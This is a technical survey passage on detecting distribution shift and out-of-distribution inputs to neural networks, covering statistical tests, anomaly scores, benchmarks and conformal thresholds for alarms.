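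Softmax outputs can help when a class is so rare that the classifier never predicts it. The class's row in the confusion matrix then contains only zeros, so the matrix is not invertible, but the softmax output for that class may still rise when the class becomes more common. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) covers both a "hard" confusion matrix, which uses predicted classes, and a "soft" one, which uses softmax outputs. Whichever matrix is used must be invertible.

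For other kinds of shift, a change in the output distribution still implies a change in the input distribution, but the input distribution can change without changing the output distribution.

### The *Failing Loudly* experiments

Rabanser and colleagues tested how well the method works without the label-shift assumption. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They compared unaltered validation images with 10 to 10,000 test images, of which they had altered 10%, 50% or all. The alterations included noise at three strengths; combinations of rotating, moving and enlarging the images; and adversarial perturbations, which are small changes calculated to mislead a network. In other experiments they removed images of one class, with or without altering the rest. They used a 5% significance level for every test and averaged the results over five random splits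 of the data.

| Representation | Test | Shifts detected, 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | KS for each class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Trained autoencoder | KS for each feature | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| 32 principal components | KS for each component | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Raw pixels | KS for each value | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS for each feature | 33% | 56% | 77% |
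| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Predicted class | chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | accuracy | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Softmax outputs did best, although most of the simulated shifts were not label shifts. Reducing the softmax outputs to a predicted class cut the detection rate at 100 images by more than half. The domain classifier had to use half of the images for training, which helps explain its poor results on small batches. The team was surprised that separate KS tests did about as well overall as MMD, despite the Bonferroni correction.

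The averages combine very different detection rates. With 10,000 images, the softmax test detected strong noise in every trial but weak noise in only 10%. It detected the removal of images from one class in 7% of trials with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. This is a label shift, so the theorem guarantees that the distribution of predictions changes, but the test may miss the change in a small batch. If one class in ten loses half its images, its share falls only from 10% to 5.3%.

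Rabanser and his co-authors also tested the published datasets unaltered and found a shift in MNIST, whose training and test images supposedly come from a random split. Many of the images that the domain classifier rated most typical of the test set were sixes. The average six in the training set leans slightly to the right, while the average six in the test set is more open and better centred. A separate KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Looking at examples led the researchers to the sixes, but they needed the averages and the separate test to establish what had changed.

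The team used the same ranking of images to check whether a shift was harmful. An expert labels the images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, and the engineer compares the network's accuracy on them with its usual accuracy. When MNIST digits were moderately rotated, moved and enlarged, accuracy on these images was much lower than usual, so the team considered the shift harmful. They also used COIL-100, which contains photographs of objects on a turntable, with views from one half of the rotation as reference data and views from the other half as new data. The tests detected this shift, but the network remained accurate. The shift in MNIST's sixes was also harmless.

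The check needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labeling the whole sample. A batch of 10,000 images would therefore need 10 to 100 labels. With only ten labels, however, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The check also selects the most unusual images. If a fault affects 5% of a batch, the network may fail on nearly all the selected images while its accuracy on the whole batch falls by at most 5 points.

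### How a shift can vanish

A test can't detect a shift from a representation that maps the old and new inputs to the same numbers. For example, a network might take images with two pixels, a and b, and use a and b as its two logits. Half of the reference images are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). A new camera adds 2 to every pixel, so the images become (3, 2) and (2, 3). The difference a − b is still 1 or −1, so the softmax outputs are still 73% and 27%, or the reverse, and no test on them can detect the new camera, however many images it uses.

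PCA also fails here. The reference images differ only in a − b, so the first principal component captures all of their variance. This component has the same values for the new images, even though their average brightness is 2.5 rather than 0.5. A monitor that also rebuilt each image from its first component would detect the change, because the reconstruction error would be 0 for every reference image and 2.8 for every new one.

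The new camera does not affect this network's predictions, but a shift can be harmful even when the distribution of outputs stays the same. Suppose a network recalls 10 of 100 women for further tests, and those 10 are the only ones with cancer. With a new scanner, it recalls 10 healthy women instead and misses all 10 cancers. The recall rate is 10% in both cases.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that such cases exist but suspect they are extremely unlikely unless someone constructs them deliberately. Results from medical imaging are less reassuring. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) changed the disease prevalence, the proportion of women and the mix of scanners in sets of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Tests on the outputs were the best at detecting changes in disease prevalence.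 But on the chest X-rays, they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women, no more than expected from false alarms alone. With 250 mammography exams, they detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, whereas MMD tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%.

### Features from inside a network

Training a network to recognise pneumonia does little to preserve information about the scanner, and each layer may discard more of it. Roschewitz and her co-authors therefore recommend self-supervised networks, whose features are not specific to any one diagnosis. They also combine both approaches by running a KS test on each class's output and one MMD test on the features, with a Bonferroni correction across all of them. With two classes, the additional test lowers the significance level for each test from 2.5% to 1.7%, a small loss of sensitivity in exchange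 for covering both kinds of shift. Their results differ from those of an earlier benchmark they cite, in which MMD tests on retinal photographs were less accurate than tests on outputs. Which test is more accurate seems to depend on the shifts and on which network supplies the features.

*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) computes a representation of each image from a chosen layer of the monitored network. It multiplies each value entering the layer by each of the weights that act on it, which gives a matrix for every image. It then averages these matrices over the training images of each class. A new image is represented by the distances between its matrix and the class averages. This gives one number per class, as with softmax, so the same KS tests apply and the engineer has no extra network to train.

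Averaged over several datasets and types of image corruption, this method had a power of 40.7% with 100 images, compared with 24.7% for softmax outputs. With 1,000 images, the figures were 80.4% and 59.2%. The largest differences came from shifts that barely changed the outputs. When the team strongly blurred half the digits in MNIST, tests with 100 images detected the blur in 92% of trials using the distances and in 5% using softmax. The method gave no gain for label shift, as the team had expected, because the outputs already summarise the network's information about the classes.

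The choice of layer also affects power. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, average power was 46.2% with softmax outputs, 44.9% with the last layer and 53.7% with a layer two steps earlier. An engineer can compare layers in advance by simulating the shifts that seem most likely.

### Small windows and delays on aerial images

Shift detection on a drone over a disaster area has to work with far fewer than 10,000 images. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested open-source monitoring tools on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. They trained networks on one collection of aerial scenes and applied them to two others, using the features just before the last layer as the representation. The shift to one of the new collections lowered the smallest network's accuracy from 98.2% to 84.4%.

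Two of the tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, compare windows of images with reference data. Detection generally improved with larger windows, but methods differed widely. For the smallest network and the collection that reduced accuracy most, Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift consistently even in windows of 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares two histograms, missed it in most windows of that size. The rankings changed with the network and the collection. The detection rate counts only windows with a real shift, so a method that raises alarms too easily would score well.

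Speed depended on the software as well as the method. The KS test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML, and Alibi-Detect's MMD test was quick because it used a graphics processor, which a small drone may lack. These timings exclude the wait for images to arrive, which is about a minute for a window of 64 at one image per second.

The third tool, PyTorch-OOD, scores each image separately and needs no window. Most of its methods took less than a millisecond per image but were much less reliable. The most accurate one scored a random image from the new collection higher than a random familiar image only 77% of the time.

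### Text and prompts

A text is usually represented by an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (Sodar and Sekseria, 2023) started with news articles that excluded sports, then tested batches of 5,000 with sports articles added. The drift was usually detected when sports articles made up 10% of a batch. But with embeddings based on word frequencies, the MMD test gave an average p-value of 0.00 even for batches with no sports articles.

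One possible cause is that they fitted the embedding to the same training articles they used as reference data. A representation tends to fit its own training data slightly better than new data from the same distribution, and a large batch can make this small difference statistically significant. Rabanser and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting their representations to training images and using separate validation images as reference data.

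The choice of embedding also affects the test's power. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) found that embeddings from larger models and from models built to encode whole sentences tended to reveal a change in class proportions sooner.

Prompts to language models vary a great deal across time and place. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied English prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They measured shift with MAUVE, which groups text embeddings into clusters and compares how often two sets of texts fall into each cluster. A score near 1 means the sets are alike. Random samples of prompts scored 0.96 on average, prompts from different periods 0.54, and prompts from different places 0.05. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text,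 was nearly the same for the shifted prompts as for random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that language models are trained on so much text that they can predict most prompts well.

They also used GPT-4o to compare models trained on mismatched prompts with models trained on prompts like those in the test. When the training and test prompts came from different time periods, the mismatched models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. When the prompts came from different groups of users, they lost 88% and won 2%, although the user groups had a slightly higher MAUVE similarity (0.61) than the time periods. The distance between embeddings is therefore a poor predictor of which kind of shift does more damage.

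Privacy rules may prevent a company from looking at prompts at all. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe a system that Microsoft uses in office software with hundreds of millions of users. Inside the protected environment, a language model helps to describe each request along 21 dimensions, such as intent, tone and length, and only these descriptions leave. For each dimension, the system measures the distance d between the category shares in real traffic and in a test set, and calculates

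alignment = 1 − d / (average d after shuffling the test set's shares among the categories),

with negative values set to 0. An older, hand-made test set for creating Excel files had an overall alignment of 0.28. A synthetic set that matched real traffic reached 0.92, and the product's average accuracy rating on it was 3.71 out of 5, compared with 4.29 on the old set. The old test set had made the product look better than it was.

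Categories are easier for an engineer to read than embeddings, but they miss any change that none of the 21 dimensions describes. The language model also makes mistakes, such as classifying rare emotions as neutral. The alignment score is not a p-value, because the shuffling rearranges categories instead of reassigning requests between real traffic and the test set.

Black-box shift detection also works for language models that choose from a list of options. The monitor in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) applies a chi-squared test to the options chosen in each window of 50 decisions. It separately measures how far each input's embedding lies from its nearest neighbours in the reference data.

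*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) turns nearest neighbours into a two-sample test by counting how many neighbours of reference points are themselves reference points. With 1,000 reference points, 200 new ones and one neighbour each, the expected count is about 833 if both samples come from the same distribution. One use of the test is to detect answers that the prompt does not support, by comparing the embeddings of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the prompt and the response. But tokens in one text depend strongly on each other, which violates the usual assumption of independence. Using one embedding per prompt reduces this problem but does not remove it, because some people send the same template repeatedly. Shuffling each user's prompts as a block, like the images of one patient, would guard against false alarms caused by these repeats.

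Monitoring prompts covers only part of what can change in a deployed language model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other things that can change: the model itself, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its rules for refusing requests. An update to the model that computes the embeddings can cause an alarm even when the prompts have not changed. Engineers can avoid this by keeping that model fixed or by recomputing the reference embeddings after every update.

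## How is a single unusual input recognised, and how reliably?

A clinician reading a mammogram needs to know whether that particular image is unusual, not whether a batch of images is. An anomaly score s(x) should be higher the more unusual the input is. Most scores need only reference data and a trained network. Scores differ in what they measure, and therefore in which unusual inputs they miss.

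### Scores from the network's outputs

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the network's largest softmax output. Writing f₁, f₂ and so on for the logits,

s(x) = 1 − max eᶠᵏ / Σ eᶠʲ.

This score is high when the network divides its softmax output among several classes. Like softmax itself, it ignores the overall level of the logits, so (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6) both give a largest output of 0.94. The energy score keeps this information:

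E(x) = −ln Σ eᶠᵏ.

The energy is −4.07 for the first list and −10.07 for the second, so the first input, which has the lower logits, counts as more unusual. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is close to the negative of that logit.

Liu, Owens and colleagues point out in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) that training tends to lower the energy of training images, because it raises the logit of the correct class. Training doesn't guarantee this, since adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the training loss. In one of their examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a softmax output of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The energies differed much more clearly, at −11.19 and −7.11.

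### Scores from distances and boundaries

Other scores use the features z just before the last layer. The Mahalanobis distance treats the features of each class c as a cloud with mean μ_c, and all the clouds as having the same shape, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest cloud:

s(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis score is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class mean. With many features, the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs hardly vary. A newer version, Mahalanobis++, first rescales each feature vector to length one. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, so that features common to every class count for less.

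The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It is the distance from z to the k-th closest reference input, z₍ₖ₎:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

With k = 1, one faulty image in the reference data can make similar faulty images look normal. A larger k guards against this but may raise the scores of rare, legitimate inputs. The monitor also has to store the reference features and search them for every new input.

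One-class methods draw a boundary around the reference data. One version finds a small sphere, with centre a and radius R, by minimising

R² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, ‖zᵢ − a‖² − R²).

The first term keeps the sphere small, and the second penalises each of the n reference inputs that falls outside. The setting ν limits the share left outside, so ν = 0.05 allows at most 5%. The score of a new input is ‖z − a‖² − R², which is positive outside the sphere. A neural network can learn the features at the same time, but its designers must prevent it from mapping every image to the centre, which would make the sphere tiny and the score useless.

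An isolation forest needs neither distances nor a boundary. It takes a sample of reference inputs and splits it repeatedly, choosing a feature and a cut-off at random each time, until every input is alone. An unusual input tends to be alone after only a few splits. If h(x) is the average number of splits over many random trees, the score is

s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n)),

where c(n) is the number of splits to expect for a sample of n inputs. For 256 inputs c(n) is about 10.2, so an input that needs 4 splits scores 0.76 and one that needs 10.2 scores 0.5. The method is fast and works well on tables of measurements. It suits raw images less well, because each split uses one number and a single pixel says little about content.

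The reconstruction error uses an autoencoder, with encoder φ and decoder ψ, trained on reference images:

s(x) = ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖².

Detecting unusual images with an autoencoder relies on it rebuilding familiar images well and others badly. However, a plain grey image is easy to rebuild whatever the training data were, and an autoencoder with too much capacity may learn to copy almost any input.

### Measuring how well a score works

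To evaluate a score, researchers compute it for familiar inputs, which come from the same distribution as the reference data, and for OOD inputs from another dataset. The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s(x_OOD) > s(x_familiar)) + ½ P(s(x_OOD) = s(x_familiar)).

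If four familiar images score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two OOD images score 3.5 and 5, the OOD image has the higher score in 7 of the 8 familiar-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank OOD inputs as more normal than familiar ones.

The other common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. The name is confusing because a "positive" here is a familiar input. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor misses when its threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and the other 5% cause false alarms.

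FPR95 and AUROC can show different amounts of improvement. Over six OOD datasets, replacing softmax with energy lowered the average FPR95 of Liu, Owens and colleagues' network from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. FPR95 describes a single threshold, while AUROC covers all of them, including many that no operator would choose. Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, a monitor with an FPR95 of zero still produces about 50 false alarms for each true one, because its threshold flags 5% of in-distribution inputs.

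### Why a generative model can prefer the wrong images

A generative model learns to produce new data like its training data. Many such models can also compute a probability density p(x), or likelihood, for any input x. The natural anomaly score is s(x) = −log p(x), which should be high for inputs unlike the training data.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that a model can assign a higher probability to unusual images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow converts images to random noise by reversible steps, so p(x), the probability it assigns to an image x, can be calculated exactly. The average of −log₂ p(x) per pixel value was 3.46 bits for unseen CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 bits for photographs of house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher probability, and over the 3,072 values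 in each image the difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers. Two other types of generative model made the same error, as did an average of five Glow models. The error did not occur when the training set was house numbers and the test set was CIFAR-10.

A model that has correctly learned its training distribution can still give inputs from a different distribution a higher likelihood on average. Suppose the training values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their average log density under the model (in natural logarithms) is −1.42. New values with mean 0 and standard deviation ½ have an average log density of −1.04 under the same model, because more of them lie near the peak.

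House numbers relate to CIFAR-10 photographs in much the same way. Their average pixel values are similar, but they vary less. For a training distribution P and a new distribution Q with the same mean, Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the difference in average log-likelihood as

½ Tr[H (Σ_Q − Σ_P)],

where Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices and H contains the second derivatives of log p at the mean. Near a peak H is negative, so a smaller variance in Q makes the whole expression positive. For a simplified version of Glow, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever values the network's weights take. The approximation is crude, but it led to a successful test: moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all.

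### Typicality and likelihood ratios

An input can have a high likelihood and still be atypical. In a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, the density, and therefore the likelihood, is highest at the mean. But almost all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 away from the mean, because there is vastly more space at that distance.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For M inputs, their statistic is

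| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − Ĥ |,

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training data. They set the threshold by drawing many random batches from held-out familiar images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with false alarms in about 1% of familiar batches.

The test works much better on small batches than on very few images, and it fails when familiar and OOD inputs have similar likelihoods. It flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in 100 classes. When Glow was trained on photographs of faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images overlapped so closely with those of faces that no threshold could separate them.

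Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, approached the problem through genetics. They wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria absent from the training data, but the likelihood separated it from familiar DNA with an AUROC of only 0.626. Much of the likelihood reflected a sequence's share of the bases G and C, which can be the same in unrelated bacteria. They regard an input as a background part, such as this share or the empty area of an image, and a semantic part, the patterns specific to the familiar classes. To cancel the background, they train a second model p₀ on copies of the training data with some letters or pixels randomly replaced, usually 10% to 20% of them. The replacements destroy the specific patterns but leave the background statistics largely intact. The ratio

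LLR(x) = log [p(x) / p₀(x)]

is then high for familiar inputs. Suppose a familiar sequence has a log-likelihood of −130 and an OOD sequence −120, so likelihood ranks them the wrong way round. If the background model gives −150 and −125, the ratios are 20 and 5, and the familiar sequence comes out ahead.

For a model trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on handwritten digits, the ratio raised the AUROC from about 0.09, an almost completely reversed ranking, to more than 0.99. The team chose the replacement rate using a third dataset of OOD images, and showed that simulated OOD data can also be used.

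Bayes' rule explains why a likelihood ratio can succeed where a likelihood alone fails. The probability that x is OOD depends on p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of familiar inputs supplies only the denominator. The background model is a guess at the numerator, which is good only if real OOD inputs share the background of familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the denominator alone may help little. They modelled the features of ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then made the model's covariances progressively cruder. The model fitted familiar images less well but detected OOD images better.

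### Do classifiers learn the features that matter?

Li and colleagues mainly criticise the use of ordinary classifiers to detect unusual inputs. A classifier learns what distinguishes its own classes from each other, but training does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because the network had not needed to learn how cats differ from dogs in order to tell cats from trucks. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

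One study tested how general the problem is, using four networks trained on ImageNet-1k and three sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) images: textures, iNaturalist images of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains unseen object classes. For each combination, it trained a linear classifier, called an "oracle", on features from both familiar and OOD images, an advantage no real monitor has. When tested on held-out images from the harder sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. A nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so the study's claim that the remaining error is irreducible for any score based on those features is slightly too strong. Still, a score fitted without any OOD images is unlikely to do better than the oracle.

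A second source of error is that useful features are mixed with irrelevant ones. The team applied PCA to familiar and OOD features together and kept the number of components, between 32 and 256, that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. Using the OOD data to choose features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the choice did not transfer to other OOD data; in one network, the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened the detection of textures and iNaturalist images. An engineer who does not know what kind of OOD input will arrive cannot make this choice in advance.

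Scores based on logits have the same overlap, because the logits are computed from the same features. They also do poorly at distinguishing ambiguous labels from unfamiliar inputs. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse may have two correct labels, so the network's outputs are uncertain even though the photograph is ordinary. When Li and colleagues compared such multi-label images with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, outputs for unfamiliar striped textures were as confident as those for familiar images. Across 14 networks, logit-based scores had an average FPR95 above 60%.

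Error falls slowly as networks get larger. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet images, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Adding an "OOD" class to the classifier worked only for inputs similar to the examples in that class. For example, a network trained with keyboards and porcupines as familiar classes, and cups and skyscrapers as OOD examples, recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters or mice.

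### Foreign inputs or likely errors?

One reply to this critique is that a monitor should catch likely errors, wherever the input comes from. Hodge and colleagues say that OOD detection should identify unsafe outputs and model uncertainty as well as invalid inputs. They also note that a model can have gaps within the range of its training data, because it failed to learn something the data contained. A monitor should flag an input that falls in such a gap, even though the input comes from the same source as the training data.

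This changes which results count as failures. A high score for the photograph with a keyboard and a mouse is a mistake if the goal is to detect foreign inputs, but reasonable if the goal is to flag doubtful predictions. An image from a new scanner doesn't need to be flagged if the network classifies it correctly. Li and colleagues partly agree, saying that many applications should aim for networks that cope with noisy images or images from other hospitals instead of flagging them. They also found that this aim can conflict with detecting unseen classes. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on a varied collection of OOD images, improved the detection of most unseen classes but cut accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes by more than 10%.

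The detector that missed the dogs failed whether its job was to catch foreign inputs or to catch the network's errors. The network can only answer aeroplane, cat or truck, so it is wrong about every dog, and any dog that passes the monitor is both a foreign input and an error. The same is true of the striped textures. For unseen classes, a high FPR95 therefore means missed errors as well as missed foreign inputs.

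### What can be proved

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm could learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs given enough familiar data. The algorithm receives n labelled familiar examples and no OOD ones, and must produce a classifier with one extra class for OOD inputs. They call the problem learnable if, as n grows, the classifier's expected error approaches the lowest error its type of model can achieve. This must happen for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration, at a rate that applies to all of them.

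Without restrictions on the distributions, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not learnable for any type of model that can label inputs as either familiar or OOD. This is because the two distributions can overlap, so the same input can come from either. The best verdict on such an input depends on how common OOD inputs are, which cannot be learned from familiar training data. The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to AUROC, which does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. However, the best ranking of inputs still depends on where the OOD inputs lie.

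Even without overlap, the problem is unlearnable for models of limited capacity that can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. Any finite training set leaves regions without data, and OOD inputs may lie in any of them. For standard fully connected networks, the problem without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, since a CIFAR-sized image can take 256³⁰⁷² values. But with one familiar class, the theorem also requires a model able to represent almost every way of dividing those values into familiar and OOD, which no practical network comes close to doing.

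The positive results need stronger assumptions. If OOD inputs always lie at least some minimum distance from familiar ones, detection is learnable with a suitable model. Under further conditions, nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best possible result as data accumulate. The minimum-distance assumption describes far-OOD inputs, which differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Near-OOD inputs, such as unseen classes that resemble familiar ones, may overlap with familiar inputs, and Fang and colleagues leave open when they are detectable. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

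Some of the pessimism about out-of-distribution (OOD) detection comes from requiring one learning rate for all cases. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) also studies non-uniform learnability, which relaxes this requirement. Several negative results become positive under this weaker definition, and the paper gives algorithms for every case it finds learnable. An engineer would still not know in advance how much data a particular case needs.

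### Results on benchmarks

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, pairs each of four familiar datasets with near-OOD and far-OOD images. Rankings of detection methods on it are unstable. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its own method was the only one to rank in the top three on all four datasets. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared scores on Swin-T, a fairly recent image network. Plain softmax reached an average AUROC of 82%. ASH, a more elaborate method that removes many of the network's internal activations before scoring, reached 45%, which is worse than chance. The paper's own method had an FPR95 of 15% on iNaturalist images and 70% on the hardest near-OOD set.

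The benchmark's rules also let developers tune their methods on a separate set of OOD images, which an engineer may not have. For CIFAR-10, this set contains 1,000 photographs from 20 categories. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that most methods were developed on everyday photographs. That paper needed a new search for settings on each benchmark when it added OpenMIBOOD's medical images and ICONIC-444's industrial ones.

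The hardest recent test comes from mistakes in ImageNet. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators compared each image with similar classes, searched the web for matching images and consulted a language model's description. They kept 655 images that they could identify as something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which was originally labelled "electric ray". Because these images were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, a detector cannot rely on differences in style or image quality.

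The team tested 21 scores on several networks. The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of these classifiers, using whichever score worked best for each dataset and measure.

| OOD images | Number | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 10,000 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO (individually checked images) | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 96.2% |
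| SSB hard (similar unseen classes) | 49,000 | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The last FPR95 is based on only 655 images, so sampling error could change it by up to about 4 percentage points, but the gap between it and the others is far larger. Some of the older datasets contain images that belong to ImageNet classes, which makes detectors look worse than they are. Picking the best of 21 scores after seeing the results overstates their performance. The new images are unusually difficult by design, since people had already mistaken them for members of the familiar classes, so they show how badly detection can fail on near-OOD inputs, but not how often it fails in everyday use.

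### Detectors that use words

Vision-language models offer another approach. They learn from images with captions, and place an image close to a text that describes it. To classify an image, one compares its embedding h(x) with the embedding t of each class name, using

a(x, t) = exp(h(x)·t / τ),

where h(x)·t measures their similarity and τ is a small constant, here 0.01. Maximum concept matching (MCM) applies softmax to the class names and uses the largest output, so it has the same blind spot as MSP. Another method, NegLabel, adds "negative" labels, which name things outside the familiar classes, and computes

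familiarity = Σ a(x, class names) / [Σ a(x, class names) + Σ a(x, negative labels)].

Suppose the photograph of the Denison barb has a similarity of 0.25 to "electric ray" and 0.15 to each of the other 999 class names. MCM gives a score of 0.96, which indicates a confident match to "electric ray". If the negative labels include "Denison barb", with a similarity of 0.30, the familiarity falls to 0.007 and the monitor can flag the image. If that name is missing and no other negative label fits, the monitor does not flag the image.

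Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much the choice of negative labels matters. Averaged over eight vision-language models, the best scoring method without negative labels had an FPR95 of 77.8% on their images. Adding labels from a general dictionary, chosen to be unlike the familiar classes, lowered this to 74.6%. Using a language model to generate 20 close relatives of each familiar class, such as similar species or instruments, lowered it to 58.6%, and the best model reached 51.3%. With the correct names of the OOD objects as negative labels, the average fell to 13.8%, and the best model reached 6.0%.

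The embeddings of these models therefore separated most of the OOD images from the familiar ones, unlike the features of the network that confused dogs with cats, but the monitor lacked the right names to compare the images with. An engineer can supply some names of likely OOD classes in advance, such as neighbouring species for a plant classifier, but an object that nobody listed may still be mistaken for something familiar.

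## How are alarm thresholds set so that false alarms stay rare?

An anomaly score leads to an alarm only once someone has chosen a threshold, and a sensible threshold depends on how rare anomalies are. A threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs, as in the benchmarks of the previous section, causes mostly false alarms if only 1 input in 1,000 is anomalous. If the detector catches 95% of the anomalies, 100,000 inputs lead to 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.9% of alarms are correct. In general, if a share π of inputs is anomalous, the detector catches a share d of them, and its false alarm rate is f, then the share of correct alarms is

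πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, f would have to be about 0.1%, roughly fifty times lower. A threshold that strict will usually miss more anomalies. The engineer has to balance these two errors, which requires a way to set f to a chosen value.

### Ranking a new input among normal ones

Conformal p-values provide this. The engineer sets aside n normal inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and computes their anomaly scores. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

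p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

If 9 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, p is 10/1,000 = 0.01. The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most some level α.

The guarantee assumes that a normal new input is exchangeable with the n calibration inputs, meaning that every order of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely. This is true, for example, if all of them are independent draws from the same distribution. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The p-value is at most k/(n + 1) exactly when the new score is among the k highest, which has a probability of k/(n + 1). With 999 calibration images, a normal image therefore has a 50 in 1,000 chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less. Ties can only raise p-values, so they make false alarms rarer.

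This argument doesn't depend on the network or on the distribution of the scores, so it applies to any of the anomaly scores in the previous section. With a poor score, the detector will miss anomalies but still have the intended false alarm rate. The calibration inputs must not come from the detector's training data, because detectors tend to give that data lower scores than other normal inputs.

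### Limiting the share of false discoveries

A fixed level α limits the share of normal inputs that cause alarms. An operator who has to check every alarm may care more about the share of alarms that are false. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this second share in a batch of inputs, with the share counted as zero if the batch has no alarms.

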